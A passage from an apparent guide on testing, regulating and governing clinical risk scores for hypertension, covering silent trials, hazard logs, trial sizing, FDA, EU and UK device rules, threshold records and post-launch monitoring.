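| Missing inputs | Share of scores that rely on a filled-in value, and share of patients with no score | Patients who rarely attend get falsely low scores |
| Time from data to score | Delay between saving a reading and producing the score | The score arrives after the patient has left |

Precision and recall are the hardest to measure, because someone has to find out which patients have uncontrolled pressure. If the clinic sends monitors only to flagged patients, it learns nothing about missed cases, and a doctor who sees the monitor can guess the score. A separate team can avoid both problems by inviting a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients to wear monitors. At the invented clinic's 30% threshold, about 6.6% of unflagged patients have uncontrolled pressure, so monitoring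 300 of them would find about 20 cases. The team must pass dangerous readings to the patient's doctor straight away, even if this affects the study.

While a model runs silently, nobody acts on its score, so the score cannot change the outcomes it predicts. This makes a gap between predicted and observed risk easier to interpret than at any later stage. A clinic can also use silent running to compare versions of a model. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study kept the old sepsis model running silently after the new one took over the alerts.

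### When the outcome is years away

Running a score for three months without showing it to clinicians can test whether it detects uncontrolled blood pressure, but that is too short to test whether a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5% is correct. One option is to apply the score to records from ten years ago and count the cardiovascular events that followed, although treatment and coding have changed since. Another is to rescale PREVENT's predictions to two or three years and check those, but fewer events occur in that time, so the results are less precise.

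The third option, which *AI as an intervention* recommends for silent trials, is to measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. For hypertension, the obvious choice is blood pressure some months later, ideally from home or 24-hour monitoring.

Trials of the score's effect need such substitutes even more, because no clinic network can wait for a trial large enough to detect a difference in cardiovascular events. A blood pressure reduction like the one in the LIGHT trial should prevent only about 3% of major cardiovascular events. If 5% of patients have an event in ten years, a trial would need roughly 330,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop in events.

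Blood pressure is a good substitute measure of the benefit of treatment because large drug trials link the two, but it does not measure harm. If a score leads doctors to overtreat frail patients, average pressure will fall and the score will look successful even if fractures increase. A test that uses blood pressure as its outcome should therefore also count falls, fainting and kidney injuries.

### Hazard analysis

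A hazard analysis lists the ways the software could hurt someone. For each hazard, the clinic writes down a cause, an effect and a safeguard.

| Hazard | Cause | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | An alert stays open after the doctor switches charts | One patient gets another's drug | Close the alert when the chart changes; show name and birth date beside the score |
| Stale reading | The software uses the last reading, however old | It flags pressure that has since fallen, or misses a rise | Show the reading's date; past an agreed age, request a new reading instead of giving a score |
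| Treatment of someone prone to falls | The score predicts strokes, not falls | More drugs lead to a faint and a broken hip | Check falls history and standing blood pressure before any new drug |
| Pregnancy | The record does not show it, and the developers excluded pregnant patients | A drug harms the fetus, or staff miss pre-eclampsia | Give no score in known pregnancy; ask before prescribing; refer high readings to maternity care |
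| Severe reading hidden by a low score | The patient is young with few other risk factors | Nobody acts on 190/125 | A separate rule for readings of 180/120 or more, which no score can switch off |

The last hazard is sorting a clinic's call list by cardiovascular score. Age affects the score more than blood pressure does, so the clinic would phone a 50-year-old woman with a systolic pressure of 200 after many older people whose pressure is normal.

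Software that prevents doctors from ordering a drug directly from the alert is a more reliable safeguard than a warning in the training slides, which a tired doctor may forget. The pregnancy safeguard needs both software and training, because software can block a score only if the record shows the pregnancy.

Rare faults also matter when software scores many patients. Software that scores 10,000 patients every night produces 3.65 million scores a year, so a one-in-a-million mix-up would happen about four times a year. For each hazard in the table, the clinic should create a fictitious patient who triggers it and check that the safeguard works, then repeat the check after every software update.

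### Usability tests and a limited pilot

In a usability test, clinicians work through fictitious patients while an observer watches. Some of the scores should be wrong so that the observer can see whether clinicians notice. The observer might learn that clinicians read "30%" as the chance of a stroke when it means the chance of uncontrolled blood pressure. If one clinician in five would make a particular mistake, a test with five clinicians has a 67% chance of revealing it, and a test with ten has an 89% chance. These tests are cheap, but people behave more carefully when watched.

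The next step is a pilot in one or two clinics, with a named person to call when something goes wrong. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this early stage of live use, covers safety and human factors. According to the atrial fibrillation review, clinician-facing studies that follow the guideline should examine overrides, automation bias, cases in which the model gives no answer, and unintended effects on workflow. The papers on the three hypertension models discussed above report only tests on past records, not pilots.

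A pilot is a poor way to measure benefit. In the American trial of blood pressure alerts, most of the drop in systolic pressure also occurred in the comparison group, so without that group the software's effect would have looked five times as large as it was. A small pilot also can't establish safety. If none of 300 patients has a serious fall, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Randomised and stepped rollouts

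To learn whether the score helps patients, a health system has to give it to some clinics, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Randomising whole clinics is usually better than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start treating the others differently.

A trial that randomizes clinics needs more patients than one that randomizes individuals, because patients at the same clinic share doctors and habits, which makes their outcomes more alike. Detecting a rise in the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 60% to 65% would take about 1,500 patients per group if their outcomes were independent. With even a weak correlation within clinics (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), it would take about 44 clinics of 100 patients each, or 4,400 patients, per group.

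In a stepped rollout, all clinics eventually get the score, but in a random order. Twelve clinics might start in four groups of three, at three-month intervals. This suits a health system that can't install the software everywhere at once, and managers may accept it more readily than leaving some clinics without the score. But because more clinics have the score as time passes, the effect of a new guideline or a winter flu season can be mistaken for an effect of the software unless the analysis accounts for the date.

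A health system can also randomise patients whose scores fall near the threshold. The invented clinic has 2,650 patients with scores between 10% and 30%, of whom 15% have uncontrolled pressure. It could phone a random half of them. If the calls halved the share with uncontrolled pressure, about 280 patients per group would be enough to detect the effect. If they cut it by only a fifth, the clinic would need about 2,000 per group, but it has only 1,325. This design tests calls in the patients people disagree about calling, while everyone above 30% still gets a call.

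### Criteria for proceeding or stopping

Whoever approves the launch should agree on the criteria before seeing any results, because a team that has spent a year on the software is likely to find almost any result acceptable. There are no standard figures for these criteria, so the table gives sample ones for the invented clinic, which wants to offer home monitoring to patients whose risk is 10% or more.

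| Stage | Proceed if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Local records | Net benefit at 10% is higher than with current practice | A simple rule, such as recalling everyone with a high last reading, does as well |
| Data feed | Every test score matches the hand calculation | Any unexplained mismatch moves a patient across the threshold |
| Silent running | At least 200 confirmed cases; precision clearly above 10% and the case rate among unflagged patients clearly below it; 95% of scores arrive before the visit ends | Observed risk near the threshold is less than half or more than twice the prediction |
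| Usability tests | Every clinician acts on a severe reading despite a low score | Anyone starts a drug for a fictitious patient because of the score alone |
| Pilot | At least 70% of flagged patients complete monitoring, and staff keep up with the work | A serious injury in which the score played a part, or a backlog for two weeks running |
| Rollout | More patients have controlled pressure, with no sign of more falls | Falls or kidney injuries clearly increase |

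"Clearly" here means that the whole 95% interval is on the acceptable side of the limit. With 2,500 patients in silent running, the model's precision at the clinic is 23%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the case rate among unflagged patients is 3%. The model therefore passes both tests easily.

Testing a small group often gives no clear result. If recall is 80% in a group with only five cases, that is too few to show whether the model passes, so the clinic has to decide in advance what it will do. Leaving the group out would deny help to people who may need it, but including it without comment would treat a lack of evidence as a pass. For a mild action such as home monitoring, the clinic can reasonably include the group, keep the ordinary rule for rechecking high readings, and set a date to count the cases again. For a drug, it should wait for more cases or get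 them from a larger health system.

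## What regulators require of hypertension risk software

A clinic sets its own criteria for launching a risk score, but a regulator may also have to approve the software. That depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device, which varies by country. A ten-year cardiovascular risk calculator can reach American doctors without government review, but in the European Union it usually needs a certificate from an outside body.

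### The American exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This guidance is not legally binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

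| To be exempt, software must | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a sensor or laboratory instrument | An office reading of 150/95 in the record | The optical trace from a watch |
| 2. Work from medical information about the patient, or from sources such as guidelines | Diagnoses, drugs and test results | A medical image |
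| 3. Support or give recommendations to a health professional | A list of treatment options | An order to start a particular drug, or any advice to patients |
| 4. Let the professional review the basis of the recommendation independently | A score shown with its inputs, evidence and limits | An unexplained score, or an alarm that needs action at once |

Software that fails any one of the four is a device.

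The FDA counts a single cuff reading as medical information but not a continuous signal, and accepts that there is a continuum between them. Its examples treat glucose readings every 30 minutes and hourly pulse readings as patterns, so the raw data from a 24-hour blood pressure monitor probably form a pattern too, though daily home readings probably do not. Another FDA example is software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily blood pressure and similar data. The agency classes it as a device because its output is urgent and specific, not because of its inputs.

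Risk scores used to fail the third criterion. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the 2022 guidance counted a risk probability for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules on software with a single output if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its first example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. The same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance.

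Another acceptable example estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Predicting uncontrolled blood pressure within a year therefore seems far enough ahead. The examples don't settle whether predictions between 24 hours and 90 days ahead would be acceptable, such as a hypertensive crisis within three days, though a crisis warning would probably count as urgent.

Law firms differ on how the change affects software that gives a single recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such software as potentially exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger read the FDA as saying that it still fails the third criterion but that the agency has chosen not to act. Their reading is closer to the FDA's wording. The difference matters because the agency can decide to act without any change in the law.

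### Four kinds of hypertension software

| Software | Likely American status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year risk calculator, such as PREVENT | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | It resembles the agency's cardiovascular example, and anyone can look up the equation |
| Record-based score that prompts a doctor to consider stronger treatment | Could fall on either side | It depends on the inputs, the wording of the prompt and what the doctor can review |
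| Watch notification of possible hypertension | Device | It analyses a sensor signal and advises the wearer |
| Software that changes a dose itself | Device | It replaces the clinician's judgement |

The record-based score is the hardest to classify. If it shows a doctor a 32% chance of uncontrolled pressure and suggests repeating the measurement, lending a home monitor or reviewing the tablets, it looks like decision support. "Add amlodipine 5 mg" looks more like an instruction, and the exception for cases with a single appropriate option fits it badly, because American doctors can choose among four first-line classes of blood pressure drug. But the FDA accepts software that recommends one specific antibiotic, and the law firm Covington (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate".

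A machine-learning model may also use inputs that are hard to justify, such as missed appointments or the time of day when past readings were taken. The FDA wants accepted sources to support an input's relevance to care, but a developer may have only the model's own accuracy as evidence. A rule that matches a patient's record to a hypertension guideline avoids this problem, and the FDA lists that function among its exempt examples.

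Software that proposes drug doses can be regulated as a medical device even if a clinician must approve each prescription. Cadence's HypertensionOS proposes starting a blood pressure drug or changing its dose, and a clinician decides whether to prescribe. *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, concludes that such specific proposals count strongly towards classifying the software as a device. The analysis relies on the FDA's 2022 guidance, but the 2026 version keeps the relevant words, "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The FDA has regulated insulin-dosing software for years. Innolitics found no authorised equivalent for blood pressure drugs, so Cadence will probably need the De Novo route, which is for devices with nothing similar already on the market.

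### What the clinician must be able to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, whose data they used, and which groups its performance is untested or variable in. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details and any missing or unexpected values.

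None of this requires the doctor to be able to redo the calculation, so a model made of hundreds of decision trees can meet the requirements. A long list of technical details might count against the model, since the FDA asks developers to avoid overloading the reader.

In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram has learned from 100,000 cases at ten sites, and its labelling gives its purpose, users and overall performance. The FDA still calls it a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

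A hypertension score that displays only "32%" would fail for the same reasons. A better display would show the last few readings with their dates, the current drugs, the factors that raised the score, a note that the kidney test is two years old, and the observed risk among similar patients who scored about 32%.

The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do, not whether doctors do it. The software's legal status therefore stays the same even if a physician with several alerts a day never opens the explanation. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design works.

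The recommended disclosures also leave out the action threshold. A developer could describe the data, inputs and validation in full without explaining why the software flags patients at 10% rather than 20%.

### Watches and wellness products

The FDA reviewed evidence about Apple's hypertension notifications before clearing them for sale. A company can avoid that review if its watch estimates blood pressure only for "general wellness".

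In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wearable that estimates blood pressure, arguing that such estimates are inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the agency's revised wellness policy of January 2026 largely drops that position. A non-invasive wearable can now show blood pressure values and trends as a wellness product if the company makes no claim about disease, the output does not guide medical care, and any values that look like clinical ones are validated.

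Under the policy, the maker of a wellness product may tell wearers that seeing a health professional could help, but may not call a result abnormal or use a clinical threshold such as 130/80. The maker has to invent its own "wellness" range, and wearers are advised to see a doctor without learning why. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people.

Google's Pixel Watch gives a monthly summary of blood pressure trends and, as Mehta reports, needs no calibration with a cuff. Whether it needs regulatory clearance depends on what Google intends the summaries for. A feature meant to identify hypertension needs clearance, while one meant only to show changes alongside sleep and exercise may not. Two watches with similar sensors and models could therefore differ in whether anyone outside the company has examined their recall and specificity. A clinic that accepts watch alerts as a reason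 for a cuff check should find out whether the feature has been cleared.

### Arguments over the 2026 loosening

The old position on risk scores was hard to defend for simple calculators. Doctors had used published cardiovascular equations for decades, and treating every such calculator as a device would have taken up reviewers' time for little gain in safety. Software also apparently had to offer a list of options even when only one made sense, and adding a bad option does not protect anyone. Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law.

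Cooley adds that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article on aviation and aerospace systems. The complaint about the citation is fair, but the concern has better evidence behind it, including the mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

The strongest reason for caution is that regulators treat very different products with the same leniency. Researchers have tested PREVENT on millions of people, and its equation is public. A new machine-learning score may have been validated only by the company that sells it, and no regulator has to check that validation before a clinic buys the score. Gonzalez and Newberger, who consider the FDA's earlier approach to low-risk software too conservative, still worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

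The FDA also made the changes without asking for public comment. A day after issuing the 6 January version, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Covington nevertheless sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because most of the earlier interpretation remains. The loosening seems reasonable for published equations, but for a new score built from health records, it leaves the clinic's own tests as the main safeguard.

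### TEMPO and HypertensionOS

A pilot called TEMPO lets some American patients use digital devices that the FDA has not authorised. It works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and pays organisations for managing chronic conditions, including hypertension.

The FDA says in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* that it may choose not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale when a manufacturer offers a device through ACCESS. It may also choose not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards. In return, a clinician must supervise treatment, the device must not pose a potential serious risk, and the manufacturer must collect data and eventually seek authorisation. Under ACCESS's own consent rule, organisations must tell patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data, according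 to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The FDA chose HypertensionOS as the second participant in its digital device pilot in August 2026, and the pilot had four participants by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. The software is for adults who have stage 2 hypertension when they start. MedTech Dive reports that it is not intended for people with heart failure, active cancer, pregnancy or kidney failure requiring dialysis.

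Becker's Behavioral Health reports that Cadence's technology uses generative AI, while Innolitics describes HypertensionOS's dosing logic as a fixed protocol with rule-based safety checks. Both could be true if the AI does tasks other than dosing. If Innolitics is right, we can infer little from HypertensionOS about how the FDA would treat a learned risk score that chooses doses.

Selection for the FDA's TEMPO pilot is not evidence that a product works. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the chosen devices. In a study of 23,638 patients in Cadence's programme, the share at their blood pressure goal rose from 21.5% to 36.6%, but there was no control group. Cadence's staff also ran the protocol by hand before HypertensionOS encoded it, so the study is at best indirect evidence about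 the software.

Cadence makes the software, employs the clinicians who review its proposals, and receives Medicare payments tied to outcomes. Innolitics suggests tracking how often those clinicians override the software. Falls, fainting and kidney injury are equally important to track, because payments tied to blood pressure control can reward adding drugs at a lower threshold.

### Federal rules on transparency and discrimination

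Since January 2025, developers of federally certified electronic record systems have had to tell users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, including who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. They also had to manage the tools' risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health technology blog, explains that a new federal rule, HTI-5, removes these duties.

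The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) completed HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives an effective date of 27 December, 60 days after publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The disclosure duty is therefore still formally in force in early December, but only for a few more weeks.

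ONC proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14. It still dropped the disclosures about predictive tools, often called model cards. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Few doctors opened the model cards, so the agency may be right, but a clinic's analyst could use them to decide whether a risk score was worth testing. Clinics can still ask for the same information in a purchasing contract. Developers who want the FDA's exemption should also have much of it ready, although nobody inspects it in advance.

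A separate federal anti-discrimination rule was issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. From May 2025, it required health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. HTI-5 amends other parts of the federal regulations and does not repeal this duty.

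The duty falls on the clinic, not the software company. It is not limited to race, so it also covers PREVENT's use of age and sex. Using them is not in itself unlawful, but the clinic should be able to explain why it does. That explanation could sensibly include a comparison of calibration and missed cases by group, though the rule does not require a particular test or set a threshold.

### The European Union

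The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the earlier directive, that software using a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device, even though it did not act on the body.

Rule 11 of the regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule could put almost any hypertension score in class III, since a missed case may end in a fatal stroke. Under European guidance, the class therefore also depends on how urgent the patient's condition is and how strongly the output influences the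 decision. A ten-year risk calculator would usually be class IIa, and software that sets doses would probably be in a higher class.

Manufacturers of software in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. A hospital that builds a score for its own patients does not need this certificate if it has a quality management system, documents the software, justifies why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and does not supply the score to another organisation.

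The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. This includes any machine-learning hypertension score in class IIa or above. Its manufacturer will have to meet requirements for training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and hospitals will have to follow the instructions and monitor the system. It is unclear whether the Act covers a published equation such as SCORE2, because a fixed formula fitted to data may not count as AI.

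These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the rules will apply to a hypertension score from 2 August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law, and it will continue to apply afterwards.

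The rules for manufacturers may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11 and moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. These rules put much standalone software in class I, especially if it does not itself diagnose disease or monitor vital functions. The manufacturer of a class I device declares that it complies and registers it with the MHRA, without an outside assessment. A cardiovascular risk calculator may therefore need a notified body's certificate in Ireland but not in England. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The MHRA has long planned to put more software in higher classes.

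In England, two NHS clinical safety standards partly fill this gap. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that installs and uses it. Both can apply whether or not the software is a medical device. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable.

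The two standards usefully divide the work between the manufacturer and the practice. The manufacturer can show that its score handles a missing cholesterol result safely, but only the practice knows whether anyone reads the worklist on Fridays. The QRISK2 error arose in the link between a calculator and a record system's diagnosis codes, and hazards of that kind can go unnoticed unless both organisations look for them.

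Regulators do not normally approve the hospital's safety case before the software goes live, and the clinical safety officer may work for the organisation that wants to use it. The quality of the review therefore depends heavily on how freely the officer can object.

### Who reviews the action threshold

None of these regimes requires a regulator to decide what ratio of harm to benefit a clinic should accept. Regulators come closest to doing so when the manufacturer fixes the threshold. By clearing Apple's feature, the FDA accepted the company's trade-off between missed cases and false alarms for that use. A European notified body likewise has to consider whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks, and it can hardly do that without knowing the threshold at which the software flags someone.

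Hospitals choose the threshold for many record-based scores. The FDA's guidance includes a similar example of exempt software, which flags test results outside a range that the laboratory or clinician has set. The agency does not ask to approve that range.

If the hypothetical clinic lowered its threshold from 30% to 10%, flagging about four times as many patients, the regulatory consequences would depend on where the clinic is and who made the threshold adjustable.

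| Situation | What the change requires |
|---|---|
| United States, software outside device rules | No notice to the FDA |
| United States, authorised device | Usually no new review if the labelling lets users choose; a manufacturer that changes a built-in threshold must assess whether it needs one |
| European Union, device | Usually no new review within the manufacturer's instructions; outside them, the hospital may take on the manufacturer's legal duties |
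| NHS in England | The hospital reassesses the hazards and updates its safety case, without outside approval |

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future changes to an AI device through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the company will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises it, the company can make those changes without a new application. A plan could include new thresholds or recalibration for local patients. It does not cover changes a hospital makes itself, and software outside device rules has no such plan.

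The distinction between changing a model and changing its settings can be artificial. If a clinic recalibrates a score that overstates risk and keeps its threshold at 7.5%, as in the earlier example, it flags the same patients as it would by leaving the model alone and raising the threshold to about 11%. A regulator may still treat the recalibration as a modification of the device and the higher threshold as a user's choice.

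A clinic can also alter a score's effect by changing the action it recommends, even if the model and threshold stay the same. At the 10% threshold, the invented clinic did better than flagging nobody if it offered home monitoring before any drug, but worse if it added a drug straight away. Changing the message from "offer home monitor" to "add drug" alters the software's intended use, which is what regulators classify, so the clinic should check the software's legal status again before making the change.

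## Clinical governance of the model and its threshold

The clinic using a risk score decides whom to flag, what to do for them and when to stop, whatever the score's legal status. There is little evidence on how to make these decisions well. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found few mature results from systems in routine care, so most advice is expert opinion.

### Who decides what

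The invented clinic of 10,000 patients could divide the work like this.

| Role | Responsibility | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner | Proposes the threshold and answers for its effects on patients | A doctor who treats hypertension |
| Safety officer | Keeps the hazard log, investigates incidents, can object to the launch | A clinician trained in risk management who does not report to the owner |
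| Data team | Checks inputs, tests updates, produces the monitoring figures | Analysts shared with neighbouring clinics |
| Committee | Approves the launch and major changes | Doctors, nurses, a pharmacist, a manager and patients |
| Holder of the off switch | Pauses the score without asking permission | The safety officer, with a deputy for nights and holidays |

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, advise health systems to separate the people who oversee a tool from those who deploy it as far as possible. In a small practice, one doctor may have to be both the tool's owner and its main user. Someone outside the practice should then approve the launch.

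Each decision also needs one named owner. In a 2024 survey by ASTP/ONC, the federal health technology office, 74% of American hospitals with predictive models said that several groups were accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four. Several groups can usefully check a model, but if four of them can switch it off, each may wait for the others to act.

Pausing a score often does little harm. At the invented clinic's 10% threshold, a week's pause delays about 67 flags, of which 15 are correct. Most of those 15 patients have probably had high blood pressure for months, and the clinic's ordinary rule for rechecking high readings still applies. One person should therefore be able to pause the score if they suspect a problem, but restarting it should require the committee's approval. The clinic also needs a plan for working without the score, and a contract that lets it turn off software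 that the supplier hosts.

An appointed safety officer also needs time to do the work. A survey of English hospital trusts and regional care boards, described by BMJ Group in August 2026, found that each had on average about one full-time safety officer for roughly 70 digital products, or three working days per product per year. Respondents' comments suggested that the actual time available was even less.

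### The threshold record

A page or two is enough to record a threshold. This is a sample for the invented clinic.

| Entry | Sample |
|---|---|
| Action | A nurse offers a week of home monitoring |
| Prohibited use | Starting or adding a drug because of the score alone |
| Outcome | Uncontrolled pressure on 24-hour monitoring at the next review |
| Score | Version 3.1, with the clinic's own recalibration |
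| Threshold | 10%, from an agreed range of 7% to 14% |
| Excluded patients | Anyone pregnant, on dialysis or without a reading in the past year |
| Evidence | In silent running, 23% of flagged and 3% of unflagged patients had uncontrolled pressure |
| Weighing of harms | Up to nine needless weeks of monitoring for each case found |
| Capacity | Staff can handle 3,800 monitors a year; the threshold requires 3,500 |
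| Dissent | One nurse wanted 20%, expecting monitors to come back late |
| Review | In 12 months, or earlier after a major change |

The dissent is worth keeping because the clinic can later check whether monitors do come back late and, if so, reconsider the threshold.

According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, every model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated. A clinic can make the date explicit by setting the software to stop showing flags if nobody completes the review on time. The owner should get a warning two months before the deadline, so that the clinic does not lose a useful score because someone was away.

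The software should also save the version, threshold and inputs used for every score. After the QRISK2 error, some affected patients had moved to practices with different record systems. NHS Digital had to alert those practices separately, according to NHS England.

### Which changes need a new test

| Change | What could go wrong | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline lowers the blood pressure goal | The score still predicts failure to reach the old goal | Validate it against the new goal and set a new threshold |
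| The supplier updates the model | The same patient gets a different percentage | Validate it locally and run it silently beside the old version |
| The laboratory feed or the cuffs change | Units change, results go missing or readings shift | Repeat the data feed checks, then run the score silently for two weeks |
| The clinic moves the threshold | Staff get more work, or miss more cases | Recalculate flags, precision and workload; the model needs no new test |
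| The clinic changes the action | The threshold no longer matches the harm of a false alarm | Weigh the harms again, check the legal status and run a pilot |
| Another clinic joins | Its patients and coding differ | Validate the score on that clinic's records |

A model update can change the effective threshold even if nobody changes the setting. Suppose a new version multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 1.5. A patient who scored 7% now scores 10%, so the clinic starts flagging people it had decided not to flag. The AUROC in the supplier's release notes would not show this change.

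The clinic may not hear about an update to the model. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, recommends that institutions keep their own record of the deployed version instead of relying on the supplier's. A simple additional check is to score the same 200 fictitious patients every night. If any result changes, somebody has altered the model or its inputs.

The committee should name a new clinical owner before the current one leaves, so that someone continues to read the monitoring reports.

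### Monitoring after launch

There are no standard limits for monitoring a hypertension score. The invented clinic might start with these.

| Measure | How often | Investigate or recalibrate if | Pause if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | Weekly | Fewer than 45 or more than 90 (67 expected) | The number doubles overnight without explanation |
| Missing inputs | Weekly | The usual share doubles | A key input is missing for a fifth of patients |
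| Backlog | Weekly | Patients wait more than two weeks for a monitor | The wait exceeds four weeks |
| Precision | Quarterly | It falls clearly below 20% | It falls clearly below 10% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Quarterly | It is outside 0.8 to 1.25 twice running | Observed risk near the threshold is less than half the prediction |
| Cases among unflagged patients | Yearly, from a random sample of 600 | More than 5% have uncontrolled pressure | The share is clearly above 10% |
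| Falls, fainting and kidney injury | Each serious case at once; totals quarterly | The rate rises | The score may have contributed to a serious injury, until the safety officer has reviewed it |

How often the clinic can check the model's precision depends on how quickly results accumulate. If 70% of flagged patients complete monitoring, the clinic gets about 200 results a month, enough to estimate precision to within six percentage points. With three months of results, it can estimate precision to within three points. Estimates for smaller groups may require a year or more of results, or data from several clinics.

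Checking too many figures too often causes alert fatigue in the data team. If the team tests ten measures every month and investigates anything outside a 95% interval, it will get about six false alarms a year even if the score is working perfectly.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect a small, lasting error sooner than separate monthly tests. For each patient, the software adds the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not) to a running total and subtracts the predicted risk. If the predictions are right on average, the total stays near zero. If the average prediction is 23% but the true rate is 28%, the total reaches about 10 after 200 patients, which could still be chance. After 600 patients it reaches about 30, roughly three times the typical random variation.

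The evidence the clinic needs before acting on a suspected fault depends on the purpose of monitoring. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) contrasts repeated validation to estimate a model's performance with monitoring to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model. The second aim makes more sense for the hypothetical clinic because a needless pause would do little harm. A hospital whose staff depend on a score to find emergencies should require stronger evidence before switching it off.

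### When acting on the score changes the outcome

Precision at the invented clinic remains meaningful after launch because the home monitor gives its result before anyone changes a drug. The invitation may lead some patients to take their tablets more carefully, which would lower precision slightly. With a score for cardiovascular events in the coming years, however, effective treatment prevents some of the predicted events, so correct predictions look too high. If a data team recalibrates the score on the observed figures, it will understate the risk of the patients whom treatment helped.

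Excluding treated patients works no better when monitoring a model than when building one, because untreated patients are disproportionately those with low predicted risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a CUSUM method that allows for treatment and tested it in simulations and on a calculator for nausea after surgery. They also studied how over-trust in a model can delay detection of its deterioration. If doctors treat nearly everyone the score flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain in whom an error could be detected.

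A holdout avoids much of this problem. The clinic chooses some patients at random and doesn't give their doctors the score, so these patients' outcomes show what happens under usual care. The invented clinic could hold out 10% of its patients for a year. Among these 1,000 people, about 100 would have uncontrolled blood pressure, enough to measure the observed-to-expected ratio to within about 20%. But the score would have correctly flagged 80 of those 100. If doctors found half of the 80 without the score, the other 40 would wait longer for treatment.

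With a 2% holdout, only eight people would have treatment delayed, but the margin of error would be about 45%. In a health system with 500,000 patients, the same 2% holdout would reduce the margin to about 6% but delay treatment for 400 people. Holdouts suit large systems better because many more patients benefit from the answer, even though more people may be harmed by the delay.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses informed consent, truth-telling and clinical equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which option is better). Equipoise usually exists when a score is launched, because few scores have been shown to help patients. A staggered rollout then provides a comparison group without withholding a proven service. Once a trial has found a benefit, a permanent holdout group is much harder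 to justify.

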